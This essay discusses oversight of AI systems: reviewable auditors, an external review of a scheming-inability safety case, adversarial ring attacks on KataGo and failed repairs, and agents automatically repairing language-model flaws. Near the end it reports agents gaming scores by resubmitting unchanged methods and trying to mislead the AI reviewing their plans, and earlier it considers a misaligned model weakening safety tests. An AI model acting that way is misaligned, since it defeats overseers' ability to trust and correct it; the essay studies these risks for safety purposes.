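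GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This suggests that the rule could pick out Sonnet 5's mistakes more easily. An auditor that is right slightly less often may be easier to supervise if people can tell when it is likely to be wrong. These agents had no reason to hide their mistakes, but an auditor with such a reason could state high confidence in all its verdicts.

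### Outside reviewers and circular dependence

Both safeguards assume that the tests and records behind them are sound. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn of a circular dependence when a company uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the systems meant to keep AI safe. A misaligned model could weaken those systems during its ordinary work, and a later, more capable model could exploit the weaknesses. Another AI auditor wouldn't help if it relied on the same weakened tests.

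Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. They are more worried that, even if no model is misaligned, staff will hand over more of the work as the AI proves itself, until they no longer understand it well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. They consider this highly plausible unless companies have strong controls. Both ratings are expert judgements, and the review reports no case of either scenario happening.

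The review itself is some evidence for using people from outside the company. It examined a document in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing it.

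The reviewers pointed to two accidents that ordinary controls had failed to prevent, even though neither involved stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 2012. The reviewers also concluded that DeepMind's tests were only weak evidence that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

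DeepMind had itself listed some weaknesses in its argument, and there is no definitive list for checking whether the reviewers found the most important ones. The reviewers had little contact with the company and worked mainly from published documents. Six people spent about four person-months on one round of review, and they leave open whether a faster version could fit AI companies' release schedules.

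## Does knowing about a flaw let people correct it?

Once people knew how an attack on KataGo worked, they could usually stop it, often with little effort. But they have not removed the weakness that the cyclic attack exploits, which is that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Whenever researchers trained an attacker against a repaired version, the attacker found a new way to win. The newest KataGo network with a published test, from May 2024, still lost most of its games to a cyclic attack.

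### Repairs that lasted

The rule against passing too early ended the pass attack but made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues found that the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The rule worked because the mistake involved a single kind of move, and a programmer could define exactly when that move was safe.

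Wu's extra training on the Flying Dagger opening also seems to have worked, and an accidental comparison supports this. Tseng and colleagues didn't have Wu's positions when they trained their transformer-based program. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early lead and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the program won.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

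Wu tried the same approach on rings in December 2022. He picked positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions.

The original adversary once won every game against KataGo without search. By May 2023, it won only 5.9% of those games, and it lost all 400 games against KataGo searching with 1,600 visits. Someone testing only this attack would have thought the flaw was almost gone.

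Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. It won 47% of 400 games against them at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the game they published, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so it had switched to a different version of the attack instead of just getting stronger.

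### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, starting with Wu's continued training on ring positions. By December 2023, KataGo had received about three times as much of this training as it had by May, and the original adversary could no longer win. But retrained adversaries still beat KataGo with the continuous cyclic attack and the gift attack. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too.

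In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues retrained an earlier adversary against the May network for 293 GPU-days, producing the big cyclic attack, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

The second defence was to train KataGo and its adversary in turn. Starting from the 2022 version of KataGo, the researchers trained it partly against the latest adversary and partly against itself, then retrained the adversary against the result. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. But it had also become weaker in ordinary play, and won about a third of its games against the 2022 version.

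A new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. At 4,096 visits, it won 4% and a second new attacker won 5%, but the adversary from the ninth round, which the researchers had trained for longer than most of its predecessors, won 59%. Someone who had tested only the two new attackers might have wrongly concluded that the defence worked as long as KataGo searched enough.

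The third defence, the transformer, also lost to a retrained ring attack. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to shrink as the program improved.

| Defence | Earlier attacks afterwards | New or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 5.9% without search, 0% at 1,600 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
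| More ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; gift attack 91% at 512 |
| Positions from both new attacks, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits; gift attack 0% at 512 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; another attack 59% at 4,096 and 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

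To a person, the ring attacks are all the same trick. Tseng and colleagues think anyone who knew how to defend against one would almost certainly know how to defend against the others. KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular rings it trained on without learning the general idea.

### Whether attacks could become too expensive

Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the compute required. They roughly estimated that raising the 47% win rate above 90% could take about 10,000 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary took 2,223 to train. The attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, including training inherited from earlier adversaries, and still won less often than the original. Search helps too, since every attack in the table that researchers tested at several settings won less often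 when KataGo examined more positions. FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, concludes that attacks have become harder but KataGo's defences are "still incomplete".

The compute figures are less reassuring for a developer who expects attackers to build on each other's work. The attack on the May 2024 network started from an earlier adversary and took only 293 more GPU-days, about a quarter of what the first retraining had taken.

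Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairing a known weakness therefore took far less compute than finding the next one. A developer must either run the search itself or wait for other people to find attacks, and some of them may not report what they find. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to find attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that expose a program to a wider range of strategies.

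Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024. Tseng and colleagues would have had to adapt their software to test the larger networks that began to appear that month. The developers were still training new networks when they released KataGo 1.16.5, so KataGo's vulnerability to the attack in 2026 is unknown.

### Working with a flaw that nobody can fix

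An overseer who can't remove a flaw can still restrict how people use the system, watch for situations that trigger the flaw, or keep a backup ready to take over.

To restrict how a flawed system is used, people need to know where the flaw matters and who controls the inputs. KataGo is still an excellent tool for reviewing ordinary games, because vulnerable rings are rare and a player who knows about them can ignore its judgement there. It would be a bad choice for a match with prize money against an opponent who might know the attack. Keeping a program private is only a partial defence, since Pelrine beat a bot he had no copy of.

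Watching for a trigger requires a description that a program can check. A closed ring of stones around enemy stones is easy to detect automatically, and an alarm based on that shape could sound as the ring closed. An alarm based on KataGo's confidence would usually come too late, because that confidence often stayed high until one move before the capture, when the ring usually could not be saved. Neither alarm would give useful warning of an unknown flaw, and the ring alarm would miss the gift attack.

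A person can serve as a fallback only if they can do better than the system at the critical moment. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over at a well-chosen moment and reliably do much better. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard. Even an amateur could defend against the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

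This is a serious failing in KataGo, but it also means an amateur could take over for a few moves and then let KataGo continue from a winning position. The definition, though, assumes an all-knowing observer who chooses when the person steps in. In practice, an alarm would have to signal when to step in, or the person would have to notice the danger while KataGo still estimated its chance of winning at 99%. If an AI system does work that no person can do, the only fallback may be to stop it, which doesn't help if stopping is dangerous.

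Tseng and colleagues also mention the option of continually updating a system while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses, as Libratus did overnight. This could work for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can see people probing it. It would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a copy and practise against it in private.

### Automated repairs to language models

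AI agents have had some success in repairing known flaws in language models, although researchers tested these repairs less severely than those in Go. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), inventing facts, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

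For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model:

1. An agent read earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a training method.
2. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

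For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method scored zero unless it improved the model's result on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

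For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all the Petri audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods only partly corrected the behaviours. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

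The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. But the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of who is better at research, but it shows that people don't have to think of the fix themselves when they have a good way to measure the flaw.

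None of the main tests used an attacker that had trained against the repaired models. The jailbreak benchmarks used three fixed kinds of disguise. Petri's auditor is a harder test because it can change its approach during a conversation, but it doesn't learn from thousands of failed attempts as the Go adversary did. KataGo also did well against the original adversary after its first ring training, and its remaining weakness became clear only when researchers retrained that adversary.

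A model can invent facts even when nobody is attacking it, so a new set of ordinary questions may be a fair test of whether this flaw has been corrected. But people who write jailbreaks or hide instructions in documents will try something else when one method stops working, so good results against a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of lasting protection. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

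Both lines of research suggest that varied training is valuable. When the agents trained a model to do well on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Tseng and colleagues think that Go programs need more varied training for their defences to work against new attacks.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used scores from the same kind of audit to choose its data, so the comparison may overstate its success.

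The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor that read their records afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The approach requires a benchmark for the flaw, so the agents can't work on flaws that nobody has learned to measure. Even with a benchmark, a repair may only seem to work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes between failing to find a solution, which people would know about, and wrongly believing that they have one. KataGo's developers know that the ring weakness survived their repairs up to May 2024 because researchers kept retraining the attacker. A developer who tests a repaired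 language model only on fixed benchmarks could wrongly believe that the flaw is gone.
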